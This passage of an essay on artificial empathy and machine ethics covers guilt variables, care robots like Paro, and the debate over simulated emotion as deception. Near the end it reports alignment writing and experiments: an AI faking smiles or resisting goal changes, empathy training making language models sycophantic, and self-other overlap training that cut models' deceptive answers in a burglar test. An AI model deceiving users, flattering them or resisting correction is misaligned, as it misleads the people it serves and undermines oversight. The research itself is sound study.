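−0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.74 + 1 × 0.52 = 0.76

In the first case, accepting the patient's refusal scores −0.76, so the program recommends trying again. In a second case, the patient refuses because of long-standing religious beliefs, which makes his decision fully autonomous. Accepting his refusal then scores 1 − 0.74 − 0.52, or −0.26, which is still lower than the 0.76 for trying again. But expert ethicists say a doctor should accept this refusal, so Pontier and Hoorn added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy.

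With this rule, the program agreed with the ethicists in all six cases that Pontier and Hoorn took from a 1989 book. This is a weak test, because the researchers knew the right answers and the program received ratings of how autonomous each patient's decision was, which is often the hardest thing for a doctor to judge. One verdict also depended on a very small margin. When a patient refuses safe surgery to remove a disfiguring growth, the program recommends trying again to persuade them only if the weight for doing good is above 0.5, and the weight used was 0.52.

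This version had no emotions. Pontier and Hoorn intended to connect it to Silicon Coppélia, an existing model of emotion and decision-making, and the result was Moral Coppélia. Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, describe how it chooses the action with the highest expected satisfaction:

expected satisfaction = *w*₁ × morality + *w*₂ × usefulness for the agent's own goals + *w*₃ × expected effect on the agent's emotions

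They tested the emotional part on two well-known dilemmas. In the trolley dilemma, most people say you should flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the footbridge dilemma, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a stranger in front of it, and most people say you shouldn't. Both actions kill one person to save five, so a program that only counted lives would treat them alike.

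Here is an illustration with invented numbers, leaving out the agent's own goals. Pushing the stranger scores 0.6 for morality but only 0.1 for emotion, while refusing scores 0.2 and 0.8. If morality has a weight of 0.8 and emotion 0.2, pushing wins by 0.50 to 0.32. If both have a weight of 0.5, refusing wins by 0.50 to 0.35. (In another model, Wilson and Scheutz (2015), in *A Model of Empathy to Shape Trolley Problem Moral Judgements*, gave empathy a part in such verdicts.)

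Pontier and colleagues also compared Moral Coppélia's decisions with those of Dutch judges in medical cases. For this, they treated autonomy as the product of freedom from interference and the ability to make a considered choice, so a patient who entirely lacks either has no autonomy. The program's decisions matched those of the judges, who sometimes allowed short-term compulsion so that a patient could make better choices later.

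In the most demanding test, the researchers asked 153 people how likely they would be to make a criminal choice in each of four situations. They fitted the model to half of the answers, then used it to predict the other half. The full model did better than versions with only the moral, rational or emotional part, which is good evidence that all three help predict what people say they would do.

But a model that accurately predicts when people will break the law is not necessarily a good guide to behaving well, and the original aim was a machine that behaves better than people. The emotional part also concerns the agent's own feelings, as in the paper's example of believing that shoplifting will be exciting. An agent that gave this part a high weight might refuse to push the stranger because pushing would feel bad, and might avoid a distressed patient for the same reason. Pontier and Hoorn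 had recommended that moral reasoning determine the final decision in a medical adviser. They thought it could count for less in a companion robot, partly because audiences may find morally perfect characters boring.

### Feelings as the source of motivation

LIDA is a *cognitive architecture*, a general design for a mind that can perceive, remember, learn and act. In its theory of attention, many small processes compete five to ten times a second, and each time the winner broadcasts its content to all the others. Wallach and colleagues proposed that the same mechanism could make moral decisions.

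LIDA represents each feeling as an item in memory with a positive or negative value. When a feeling is part of the broadcast, it makes associated actions more or less likely. Feelings are LIDA's only source of motivation, so they have a larger role than in the adaptor or Moral Coppélia.

For harder decisions, the agent goes through something like an inner debate. In Wallach and colleagues' example, someone is tempted to copy expensive software from work onto a home computer. One process proposes copying it, which starts a timer. Another retrieves the rule "thou shalt not steal" and objects, which stops the timer. A third might counter that the software would be used mostly for work, which restarts the timer. If it runs out before another objection, the agent will normally copy the software. After enough similar debates, negative feelings become attached to the rule, which can then suppress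 the idea before any debate begins.

To prevent endless arguments, the timer gets shorter each time, and each proposal or objection weakens whenever it wins attention. A sound objection can therefore lose without being answered, because it was weaker at the start. Wallach and colleagues accept that LIDA is morally neutral and that an agent might act on strong impulses without considering other people. They also warn that negative feelings can become attached to outsiders and turn into prejudice.

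Little of the moral proposal existed as software. Parts of LIDA were running, and its predecessor, IDA, found new postings for US sailors. But nobody had designed the processes for detecting morally relevant information. LIDA also had no theory of mind, and its developers had not implemented a way for it to reconsider its own rules. The software-copying debate is a hypothetical example of how a finished agent might work. Franklin (2014) reports simulations that reproduced known experimental data, but still describes some parts of LIDA as conceptual.

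### What a guilt variable can and can't do

In the adaptor, guilt is a number with a fixed effect on what the robot may do. Moral Coppélia and LIDA also represent feelings as numbers, though LIDA can learn new associations between feelings and actions. Wallach and colleagues wonder whether a number can "carry the full import of the feeling". For the people a robot might hurt, the number's effect on the robot's actions matters more. In most of the agents that expressed empathy, disconnecting the face and voice would not have changed the agent's other actions. By contrast, guilt makes the helicopter give up weapons whether or not anyone is watching, and its mission may fail as a result.

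However, it responds only to the kinds of harm its designers listed. If it terrified a village for weeks without hitting anything, its guilt would stay at zero unless an operator criticised it. An enemy who knew the rule could also disarm it by hiding civilians near a target. Balkenius and Canamero propose that robots learn moral emotions by observing others. A robot might then recognise harms its designers had not listed, but it could also learn other people's indifference to them.

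Guilt could also make a machine more trustworthy to others. In Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor's *Moral Guilt*, simulated agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which they also judge outcomes by their moral values, and the strength of their guilt affects their choices. *guilt for nonhumans* argues that people can rely more on promises from somebody prone to guilt. This works among people because guilt is hard to fake. Any program can produce an apology, so its partners would need to inspect its code or record for evidence of guilt.

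### How few systems anyone tested

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, 2020), a survey of the field, found that more than half of the papers it reviewed had only an informal evaluation or none. It lists Pontier and Hoorn's program as tested against experts, an earlier design of Arkin's as illustrated with example scenarios, and the LIDA proposal as not evaluated. The survey covered 49 papers, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024).

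Researchers in machine ethics don't agree on the right answers to moral questions. Experts in ethics disagree, majorities have approved of slavery, and the law doesn't cover most everyday lies. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) found no consensus on how to validate machine ethics systems or on which ethics to put into them.

Arkin and colleagues should have compared their guilt formula with something simpler. They could have run the same missions with a plain rule, such as "deactivate the bombs after one serious underestimate", to find out whether the formula added anything. Newer work has a similar weakness. Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed systems that learn ethical behaviour from rewards and found that research teams rarely used the same test. The teams generally compared their systems with versions that had no ethics, rather than with a rival approach.

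### Is it enough to seem moral?

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2010 that robots might not need real emotions to take part in moral life. He began with the worry that a robot following rules without feeling anything would resemble a psychopath. But people can't observe one another's feelings directly, so they judge whether someone is sorry, for example, by how that person looks and behaves. If human morality already relies on appearances, a robot that convincingly appeared to have emotions could be "quasi-moral", and people might accept it as such in practice.

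This approach lets people decide how to treat a robot without first finding out whether it is conscious. It also suits the current state of the field, since *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that there may currently be no artificial moral agents in the strong sense. But Nora has better evidence about Tom than his expression, because she knows that he is built much as she is and has seen how he behaves after an apology. A designer can give a robot a remorseful face without any mechanism that changes what the robot does next. People who judged by appearances would wrongly trust that robot over the helicopter, which has the mechanism but no face.

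Matthias Scheutz, who studies human-robot interaction, described an "affect dilemma" in 2012. Robots designed without emotion may hurt people by failing to respond to their feelings, but adding emotion creates new risks, such as stronger attachments to machines that can't return them. The dilemma is less severe if designers treat the emotional mechanism and its outward display as separate choices. For example, Arkin's helicopter has a guilt variable that restricts its actions, but people are unlikely to become attached to it. Separating the two is harder in a care robot because patients may need to see it respond to their feelings.

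## Is simulated empathy a deception?

A patient who sees a care robot respond to her feelings may conclude that it cares about her. Some philosophers think that whoever gave her the robot has then deceived her, and that the deception is wrong even if it makes her happier.

### The argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the case in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). The main target was AIBO, a robot dog that showed six "emotions" by wagging its tail or changing the colour and shape of its eyes. Its maker, Sony, advertised it as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", and some researchers hoped that robot pets would comfort lonely older people. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, extended the argument to robots that look after older people. It goes roughly like this:

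1. The robot feels nothing for the person.
2. The person feels loved or cared for only because they believe, perhaps unconsciously, that it does.
3. Comfort that depends on this mistake doesn't improve the person's life, and may harm it.
4. It is therefore wrong to provide the robot if you intend or foresee the mistake.

Sparrow argues that a pleasant false belief can be bad for someone, and imagines a virtual reality machine that convinces bedridden grandparents they are going to dances and skiing. They would be overjoyed, but few people would consider this an acceptable way to treat them. Most people want to have friends, not just believe they have them. Sparrow and Sparrow add that deceiving people for their own good still manipulates them, which violates Immanuel Kant's principle of respecting others as ends in themselves.

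The machine is a more extreme case than a robot pet because it replaces the grandparents' whole lives, whereas someone who is wrong about a robot pet can still be right about everything else. The comparison fits better when the robot replaces human visitors.

Sparrow doesn't object to robots as entertainment, and puts them in the same category as a television or a spinning top. His argument also wouldn't apply if a robot really had feelings, though building one that could suffer would raise other moral problems.

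Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, similarly objects that a robot expressing concern suggests a mutual relationship that doesn't exist. *Robot Betrayal* (Danaher, 2020) quotes the line "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". *Embodied conversational agents* (Aylett et al., 2023) quotes a speaker who was still making the objection at a 2022 robotics conference, and who said that any companionship an older person imagines with a robot can only rest on deception.

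Sparrow and Sparrow also have an argument that doesn't depend on deception. They expect managers to use robots to employ fewer people, because staff account for 75 to 80 per cent of operating costs in Australian high-care homes. For some residents, the person who cleans the room is their main human contact. Losing that contact would be bad for them even if they fully understood what the robot was.

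### Do users have to be mistaken?

Sparrow accepts that AIBO's owners know it is a robot. If they still say they love it as they would a real dog, he concludes that they must subconsciously hold false beliefs. This claim is very hard to test, because an owner who denies being mistaken still counts as mistaken.

Peter Kahn and Batya Friedman studied what AIBO owners wrote in an online chatroom. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*, fewer than 10 per cent of those who shared their feelings suggested that the robot had rights or deserved blame for misbehaving. This is some evidence that people can feel affection for a robot without being confused about what it is. It isn't conclusive, because people can believe that a pet is fond of them without having any view about its rights.

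A simpler explanation than subconscious belief is that a robot's emotional signals trigger immediate reactions that don't depend on beliefs about its mind, as Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel argue in work that Danaher discusses. People who felt sorry for a choking toy dinosaur could have been reacting this way. Coeckelbergh (2018) compares such illusions to a magic show, which the magician and the audience create together. The audience can enjoy a trick while knowing it is a trick.

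Sparrow and Sparrow concede that people might enjoy a robot without being deluded about it, but they expect the benefit to be small and brief, like that of an interesting view from the window. Two experiments are relevant to this prediction about what makes robots comforting.

In *Engagement vs. Deceit* (2009), Bickmore, Schulman and Yin tested a more explicit falsehood. Their virtual exercise counsellor talked to users daily and told them stories from human lives. Some users heard the stories in the first person, as the counsellor's own history, while others heard them as stories about humans the counsellor knew. The second version was also misleading, since a program has no acquaintances.

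A later paper, *What Kind of Stories Should a Virtual Human Swap?*, summarises the results. Users who heard first-person stories enjoyed them more and were more likely to talk to the counsellor. The two groups did not differ significantly in how dishonest they felt the counsellor was.

The stories were about losing weight, which a character without a body can't do, so users may have treated them as fiction and played along. But users who believed the stories wouldn't think the counsellor dishonest either. A rating of dishonesty can't distinguish these two groups, but asking users what they believed about the counsellor's past could. The result also gives designers a reason to choose the more deceptive version, because people used it more.

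### The robot seal and the switched-off seal

Paro is a furry robot that looks like a baby seal. It has sensors for touch and sound, moves its head, flippers and tail, and coos. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a systematic review, explains that a basic model of emotion lets Paro display states such as happiness, anger and sleepiness. The review lists seven studies that found significant benefits for well-being, including less loneliness in two. To find out whether the simulated emotions matter, though, researchers have to compare Paro with something similar without them.

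In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (2017), a trial with 415 people with dementia, Moyle and colleagues randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes to three groups. In nine homes, residents had Paro to themselves for 15 minutes, three times a week for ten weeks. In ten others, residents had the same sessions with a Paro that was just a plush toy, with its robotic features disabled. The remaining nine homes continued with their usual care.

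Videos showed that residents talked to and looked at the working Paro more than the plush version. Compared with usual care, both versions reduced the time that residents showed no particular emotion, and the estimated reduction was slightly larger for the plush toy. Paro also increased pleasure compared with usual care, but it was not significantly better than the toy on any measure of mood. In the videos, residents with Paro were less agitated than those receiving usual care, but a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the groups.

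If Paro comforted residents mainly by seeming to have feelings, it should have comforted them much less with that behavior switched off. The trial gives little sign of that, although a toy that matches Paro on average could still be less effective for some residents. Much of the comfort more plausibly comes from having something soft to hold.

The trial measured residents' engagement, mood and agitation but not what they thought Paro was, so it doesn't show that they were comforted without believing the seal was alive. People with dementia can believe that an ordinary doll is a real baby, and some residents may have thought that even the switched-off seal was alive.

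Another result suggests that people may not need to mistake a robot for a real animal to benefit from it. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technology for dementia, describes a ten-week study in which people with less severe cognitive impairment gained more from Paro. They were presumably less likely to mistake it for a real seal. But people with milder dementia may respond better to most activities, so this is only weak evidence against the Sparrows' view.

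The trial raises a different problem for care homes. Paro's movements and sounds, which may add to the deception, did not clearly improve residents' mood. They did get residents to talk and look more, which may be worthwhile for someone who is usually withdrawn.

### Does the feeling have to be real?

Mark Coeckelbergh, who had argued that robots might only need to appear moral, also questioned the demand for real emotions. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012), he asks what "real" would mean. If it means that an emotion comes from a living body, then people already respond happily to animated characters, which have no living bodies. If it means that an emotion expresses an inner self, then the demand relies on a fairly recent Western idea that Buddhist and other traditions reject. He suggests asking whether a response is appropriate to the situation instead of whether it is authentic.

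Fischer argues in *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Emotional) Actors* that much human emotional expression is social convention. If a receptionist says "I'm sorry to hear that" when Tom mentions his rejection letter, he won't think she is grieving for him.

These are good replies to anyone who objects to every display of emotion that isn't felt. They work less well against the Sparrows, who are concerned with people who want somebody to care about them. Even without a theory of the inner self, you can see the difference between a friend who would notice your absence and one who wouldn't. Tom can take the receptionist's sympathy lightly because he doesn't rely on her for friendship.

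Coeckelbergh also accuses the critics of paternalism, since they tell people who enjoy a robot's company that experts know better. This objection applies less to the Sparrows, who want a representative group of older people to consider care robots at length, question researchers and critics, and then vote. The alternatives would have to include human care, even if that meant fewer hours of care. The Sparrows predict that the group would reject most of the proposed robots, but the vote could prove them wrong.

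Coeckelbergh advises designers to avoid giving an impression of deceit if they want people to trust their robots, at least while people still value authenticity.

### Three things a robot can misrepresent

Danaher thinks the debate has mixed up several kinds of deception.

| Kind | What the robot does | Example | Danaher's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| External state | Misleads people about the world | A medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment | The rules for humans apply |
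| Superficial state | Signals a feeling or ability it lacks | A robot says it is sorry but feels nothing | Usually not deception |
| Hidden state | Conceals an ability it has | A robot looks away while a hidden camera keeps recording | Can be a betrayal |

Danaher bases his view of the robot that says it is sorry on what he calls *ethical behaviourism*. Like Coeckelbergh's argument about moral appearances, it starts from the fact that people judge one another's feelings by behaviour, which Danaher considers the best evidence available. He argues that if a robot behaves consistently and completely as though it cares, people are justified in treating its care as genuine. This claim is about evidence and leaves open what feelings ultimately are.

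But a machine's design can be better evidence of whether it feels anything than its behaviour is. Laura, the health adviser, told patients with schizophrenia that it would miss them, but its script showed that it had nothing resembling a capacity to miss someone. Danaher argues that the lack of a biological body or brain shouldn't outweigh consistent behaviour. A design that disconnects a sympathetic display from everything else the machine does is much more relevant evidence than the absence of biology.

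Danaher could reply that Laura's behaviour was too limited to pass his test. That seems right, and it applies to most of the older agents. But he thinks limited affection is incomplete rather than false, which is hard to accept when the program specifically promises to miss somebody.

Danaher's account of hidden states is more convincing. A companion robot encourages people to confide in it, so using it to spy on them abuses their trust in a way that an ordinary security camera does not. Danaher thinks this is a betrayal because a robot can be a real friend to its user, but the conclusion doesn't need that premise. A company that secretly records a lonely customer through her robot betrays her trust even if the robot was never her friend.

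### Deception without a deceiver

Some philosophers argue that deception requires intent, so social robots don't deceive people. Coeckelbergh points out that robots have no intentions, and that their designers usually want people to accept the robots, not to fool anyone. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021), Sharkey and Sharkey reply that false beliefs can arise without anyone intending them. A moth's camouflage deceives birds although no one planned it. Toy makers didn't design baby dolls for people with dementia, but some who receive one in a care home try to feed it or give up their bed so it can sleep.

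On this view, Paro can deceive a resident even though its makers only wanted it to soothe people and remind them of a pet. Sharkey and Sharkey hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harmful mistakes that they should have foreseen. Decades of research have shown how readily people treat machines as alive, so makers of companion robots would find it difficult to claim that they could not have foreseen this.

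Unlike the Sparrows, they don't think that such deception is wrong in itself. It depends on the effects, so a robot pet that relieves someone's distress may be acceptable. The harms that worry them include the following:

- relatives visit less because they think the robot is company enough;
- people confide in a robot without realising where the information goes;
- people follow its advice because it seems to understand them;
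- institutions give it decisions that it isn't competent to make, such as whether a child is about to do something dangerous.

Lonely people are more likely to see human qualities in machines, so those who most need company may also be the easiest to mislead. Turkle fears that sympathetic robots could hinder the development of empathy in children. Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that there is little clear evidence about long-term harm, and it would be unethical to test this by raising children with only robots for company. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) began a field study with older adults because so little was known about the effects of emotional deception over time.

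I find this version of the objection more useful than the original because it makes clear what researchers should measure. The Paro trial recorded residents' moods but would not have detected a fall in family visits. A trial that measured visits and staff time would test for the more serious harm.

### What disclosure can repair

British research funders' principles of robotics state that designers shouldn't use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. Matthias Scheutz went further and suggested a legal requirement for robots to keep reminding people that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that such reminders would prevent attachment, and warn that they could spoil the comfort a robot pet provides.

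Lawmakers have since adopted milder versions for software. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires a clear notice if a reasonable user might think they were talking to a human. Users known to be minors must also get a reminder at least every three hours. The European Union's AI Act also requires telling people they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

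These rules address the mistake of thinking a machine is human, but the Sparrows worry that users will believe a machine cares about them. People can tell that Paro isn't human without a notice, and even a user who knows that a companion is artificial can believe that it cares. Lim and Yalçin imagine someone asking a sympathetic robot, "Do you really feel sorry?" Telling users that the robot is a machine doesn't answer that question for those who think machines can have feelings.

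More specific information would help users more. Laura's users needed to know that it couldn't call anyone if they were in danger. The owner of a companion robot needs to know whether it records conversations, who can listen to them, and whether the maker earns money from the robot's recommendations. The AI Act similarly requires organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. With such information, an adult who enjoys a robot's sympathy can decide how far to rely on it. The charge of deception then has little force, though the robot may still be a poor substitute for company.

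Disclosure helps a resident with advanced dementia much less, because she may not understand the notice or may forget it within minutes. Repeating it could upset her without correcting her mistake. She also can't agree to play along, so the people who give her the robot have to justify it on her behalf. If she said earlier in her illness whether she would want such a robot, her answer should count for a lot.

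Sharkey and Sharkey propose banning the use of such robots with young children and vulnerable older people unless the manufacturer provides convincing evidence of benefit, much as a drug company must. Paro's maker could cite the increase in engagement, but a care home that wanted to improve residents' mood could reasonably try the plush seal first. The home would still have to provide human company with either seal. If managers used one as a reason to cut staff, the Sparrows' argument about lost contact would apply in full, whatever the residents believed about the seal.

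## Why this research did not become an alignment programme

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good for people. Most alignment researchers did not start with artificial empathy, though it might have been an obvious choice, since a machine that cared about people would presumably be safer than one that didn't. Nobody appears to have investigated why. Some likely reasons appear in what empathy and alignment researchers wrote about their aims, and others are inferred from what they built.

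### Different aims and different measures

The best-documented reason is that empathy researchers and alignment researchers had different goals. The VICTEC project, which began in 2001, wanted its characters to show empathy for one another and to trigger it in users. Aylett repeated these two goals fifteen years later. Also in 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* what design would make an AI at least as capable as a human act benevolently. A character could meet both of VICTEC's goals without having any goal about a real person's welfare. According to Suh and colleagues, later researchers pursued digital empathy because they expected it to increase users' engagement and satisfaction.

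Their measures followed from these aims. A team that judges an agent by perceived empathy gains nothing from a motive that users can't see. Suh and colleagues openly replaced the motivational part of empathy with behaviours a user can observe, such as supportive remarks. Alignment researchers also need to know what a system will do when nobody is rating it.

This explanation doesn't apply to machine ethics. Winfield and Arkin cared about what robots did to people, and Winfield's rescuing robots were closer to an alignment experiment than anything else of the period. But Winfield lost confidence in the approach after showing how easily someone could reverse a robot's values.

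### Narrow systems and weak agents

It is less certain how much the technology mattered. Designers built most empathic agents for one game or one lesson, so an alignment researcher looking for a general method would have found little to reuse. The agents could also do too little for their goals to matter much. However, the first alignment researchers who tried empathy used small, hand-built worlds with even simpler agents, so neither problem can have been decisive.

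The weakness of their machines helps explain why roboticists could ignore a danger that alignment writers considered obvious. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then making that happiness the built-in value of more intelligent machines. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky objected that examples of smiles don't determine what else counts as a smile, so a superintelligent machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that such a machine would recognise expressions better than people do and wouldn't make such a silly mistake.

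Yudkowsky's stronger objection is that even a machine that recognised smiles perfectly could force people's faces into permanent smiles. It would seem well behaved only while it was too weak to get smiles except by pleasing people.

Tega was a small version of Hibbard's plan because its reward came from software that read children's faces. It had only seven responses to choose from, so its designers had no practical reason to ask what it would do with more power.

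### Doubts among alignment writers

Yudkowsky also doubted that an advanced AI would need empathy. In *Sympathetic Minds*, an essay from 2009, "empathy" means predicting other people by making your own brain behave like theirs, and "sympathy" means also being pleased or hurt when they are. He argued that people predict one another this way because a brain is too complicated to work out from scratch and they already have a similar one. An AI could build a separate model of a person without putting itself into a similar state. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would treat people as machines with buttons, and it might display a smile to make them cooperate.

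This is a good argument against expecting sympathy to appear by itself in any intelligent system. It doesn't show that designers couldn't build sympathy in, and Yudkowsky didn't claim that it did.

Another essay, *Detached Lever Fallacy*, bears directly on developmental robotics. The title refers to a spaceship captain who pulls a lever off an alien ship and expects it to work on his own. Yudkowsky thought that expecting a kind upbringing to make an AI kind was the same mistake. A kind upbringing works on children because evolution gave them complex machinery for responding to kindness, and it would do nothing for an AI without that machinery. Behaviour that depends on upbringing also takes more design than behaviour that doesn't, just as an animal that grows a thick coat only in winter needs a way of sensing the cold. Yudkowsky therefore thought unconditional niceness would be easier to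 program than niceness that depends on good parents.

The robots fit this argument fairly well. MEI learned different ways of expressing distress from kind and harsh caregivers, but only because its designers had supplied its bodily states and its method of learning. Asada wanted to specify as little as possible, and nothing in his scheme favoured sympathy over schadenfreude. If Heyes is right that people learn to match one another's emotions, the mechanism for matching may be simpler than Yudkowsky assumed, but a robot would still need something to make it respond to a matched emotion by helping.

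Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats upbringing as one possible answer to the "value-loading problem" of getting an AI to pursue your goals. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, describes a method called associative value accretion, in which an AI starts with some mechanism for acquiring values and picks them up from experience, as people seem to. Bostrom thinks timing is a difficulty for any such method, because a simple AI may be unable to represent anything as complex as human welfare, while a superintelligent one may resist attempts to change its goals. People rarely try to stop themselves acquiring new values, but Bostrom thinks this is partly because they don't consistently maximise anything.

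The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that understanding human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI, and that an AI good at manipulating people would need to understand it anyway. Given that understanding, he found it hard to see why getting the AI to follow ethics should be difficult. Language models have since made his claim about understanding ethics look plausible. His argument about following ethics is weaker, since Winfield's helpful and harmful robots understood the shell game equally well.

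Alignment writers also disagree about whether empathy could arise by accident. Conjecture's *empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* considers an AI that learns to predict how good or bad a situation will be for itself. If it represents "I am hurt" and "Tom is hurt" in similar ways, it may treat the second as somewhat bad too. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Steven Byrnes replies that adults who like tofu don't come to like feta just because the two are similar. They learn that the foods are different and form separate feelings about each. An AI with enough experience, he argues, would likewise learn that Tom's injuries don't harm it. It might still treat them as bad early in training, but Byrnes's argument is a reason not to rely on this.

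### How language models replaced the pipeline

Designers of the older agents could inspect each step between recognising a feeling and expressing a response. Lim and Yalçin explain that deep neural networks removed the need for a separate controller by connecting an agent's perceptions directly to its actions.

If Tom types that he didn't get the job, a language model produces a likely reply one piece at a time. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including many similar messages and people's replies to them, and its developers have usually trained it further on people's ratings. Its reply may suit Tom better than anything in Laura's script, though nobody wrote a rule about rejection letters or a variable for sympathy. The network may well contain some representation of Tom's disappointment, but its developers can't simply look up the number, as EMMA's could.

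The change was less complete for robots. Lim and Yalçin point out that processing delays and hardware limits still make it hard to coordinate speech, face and movement in real time.

Empathy became relevant to alignment in a new way once the same systems served as both sympathetic companions and general-purpose assistants. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that this training also made models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users who are wrong. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy itself is to blame. Yet when its researchers rewarded one small model for empathy, the model's empathy scores rose, its honesty and recall of facts got worse, and it became slightly more sycophantic, though this was a single training run. The researchers suggest rewarding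 empathy and correctness together, which seems sensible because a reward for empathy alone gives a model no reason to tell a user that their application is full of mistakes.

### Swapping places with a cat

Some researchers had already tried to use empathy to change what an agent pursues. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, started from Q-learning, in which a program learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Their agent also imagines changing places with another agent and estimates how good that position would be for itself. It then trains on a weighted average:

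target value = *β* × own value + (1 − *β*) × value from the other's place

At *β* = 1 the agent is entirely selfish. Suppose a robot can drive through a cat, which is worth 10 from the robot's position and 2 from the cat's, or drive around it, which is worth 8 and 9. A selfish robot drives through the cat. At *β* = 0.5 the robot averages the two values for each option, getting 6 for driving through and 8.5 for driving around, so it drives around.

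Bussmann and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where a robot earned one point for every step it stayed in operation. A cat wandered at random, and the direction of a collision determined which one was harmed. Selfish robots survived longer because harming the cat removed the only danger. Less selfish robots harmed it less often and learned more slowly, but eventually survived without hurting it. In a second grid, a robot and a human collected batteries, and each extra battery was worth less to whoever already had more. They shared most equally at *β* = 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer than the human.

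Bussmann and colleagues' agent gives up some of its own reward for another, unlike an agent that only selects a sympathetic reply. But it judges the other's position by its own standards, which repeats the old fault of self-projection. They give the example of a robot that earns a reward for plugging itself into a wall, which would not benefit a cat. They also programmed the swap of positions by hand and let the robot imagine the cat's position even when the cat was out of sight.

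*EMOTE* (2023) addresses the first problem by inferring the other agent's rewards from its behaviour. One of its environments directly tests whether the learning agent will give up some reward to press a button that opens a door for another agent. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, kept the older idea of modulation. Their agents give some of their rewards to others, and they adjust how much they give based on what they have learned about their relationships, so that others can't exploit them.

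### Artificial pain and a broken vat

Other researchers returned to Asada's idea that a machine needs something at stake. In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argued in *Science Robotics* that robots with only cognitive empathy or a display of empathy could behave like sociopaths. The group included Antonio Damasio, whose terms MEI's designers had borrowed. They proposed robots that would have vulnerable bodies and share others' distress, but they reported no experimental results and did not explain why such a robot would help someone instead of escaping from the shared distress.

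Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built working models. In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) complain that affective computing treats emotion as "a mere label". Their agent predicts what it should sense from its own body, and a mismatch caused by damage acts as pain. It learns to connect pain with the outward signs of pain, so seeing those signs in a companion activates its own pain state. Some of its simulated neurons respond only to its own actions, so it can tell its own pain from its companion's, which Watanabe's robot couldn't do. In a simple grid world, the agent rescued its companion.

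*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) connected shared distress to motivation. Another's distress suppresses a signal modelled on dopamine, and the agent learns to act in ways that restore the signal. In a rescue, a game between several agents and a scenario with robots, agents with more empathy were more willing to interrupt their own tasks to help. However, the designers also added a factor, based on moral philosophy, that puts altruism first, so the agents' consistent self-sacrifice is not evidence that shared distress alone would produce it.

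*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a vat to save a drowning child. The agent earns a point for reaching a goal and loses a hundredth of a point per step. This reward includes no term for vats or people. Two extra terms, which the agent computes from its own experience, encourage it to help others and discourage irreversible damage. The agent can learn that being stuck in a vat is bad by getting stuck in one itself.

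| Situation and measure | Task reward only | With empathy | With empathy and damage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat in the way: vats left intact | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Person trapped off the route: people rescued | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Careful rescue needs a detour: people rescued | 4% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Careful rescue needs a detour: vats left intact | 97% | 56% | 52% |

The second row is good evidence that the empathy term changes what the agent does, even when this makes it do worse at its task. Tong and colleagues also report that Empathic DQN, the 2019 method, often failed when a rescue required a detour. The last row is less impressive because their own agent left slightly fewer vats intact on average than the version without the damage penalty, although they say it takes a longer route to avoid smashing an extra vat.

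### Overlap between self and other

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, applied an idea from empathy research to language models. Brain studies suggest that people who do extremely altruistic things respond more similarly to their own distress and other people's, and that people with psychopathic traits show less of this overlap. The researchers trained models to have more of it:

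1. They give the model a sentence about itself, such as one in which it wants to steal an item and must suggest a room to itself.
2. They give it the same sentence about someone called Bob.
3. They measure the difference between the model's internal activity in the two cases.
4. They adjust the model to make that difference smaller.

In the test, a burglar named Bob asks where an expensive object is. The model's goal is also to get that object, so naming the room with the cheap object counts as deception.

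| Model | Deceptive before | When told to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The models could still tell what Bob believed when his beliefs differed from theirs, and accuracy fell only for the largest model, from 100 to 95 per cent. The effect carried over to a story about a treasure hunt in the two larger models, which stopped deceiving entirely, but Mistral still deceived 99.7 per cent of the time.

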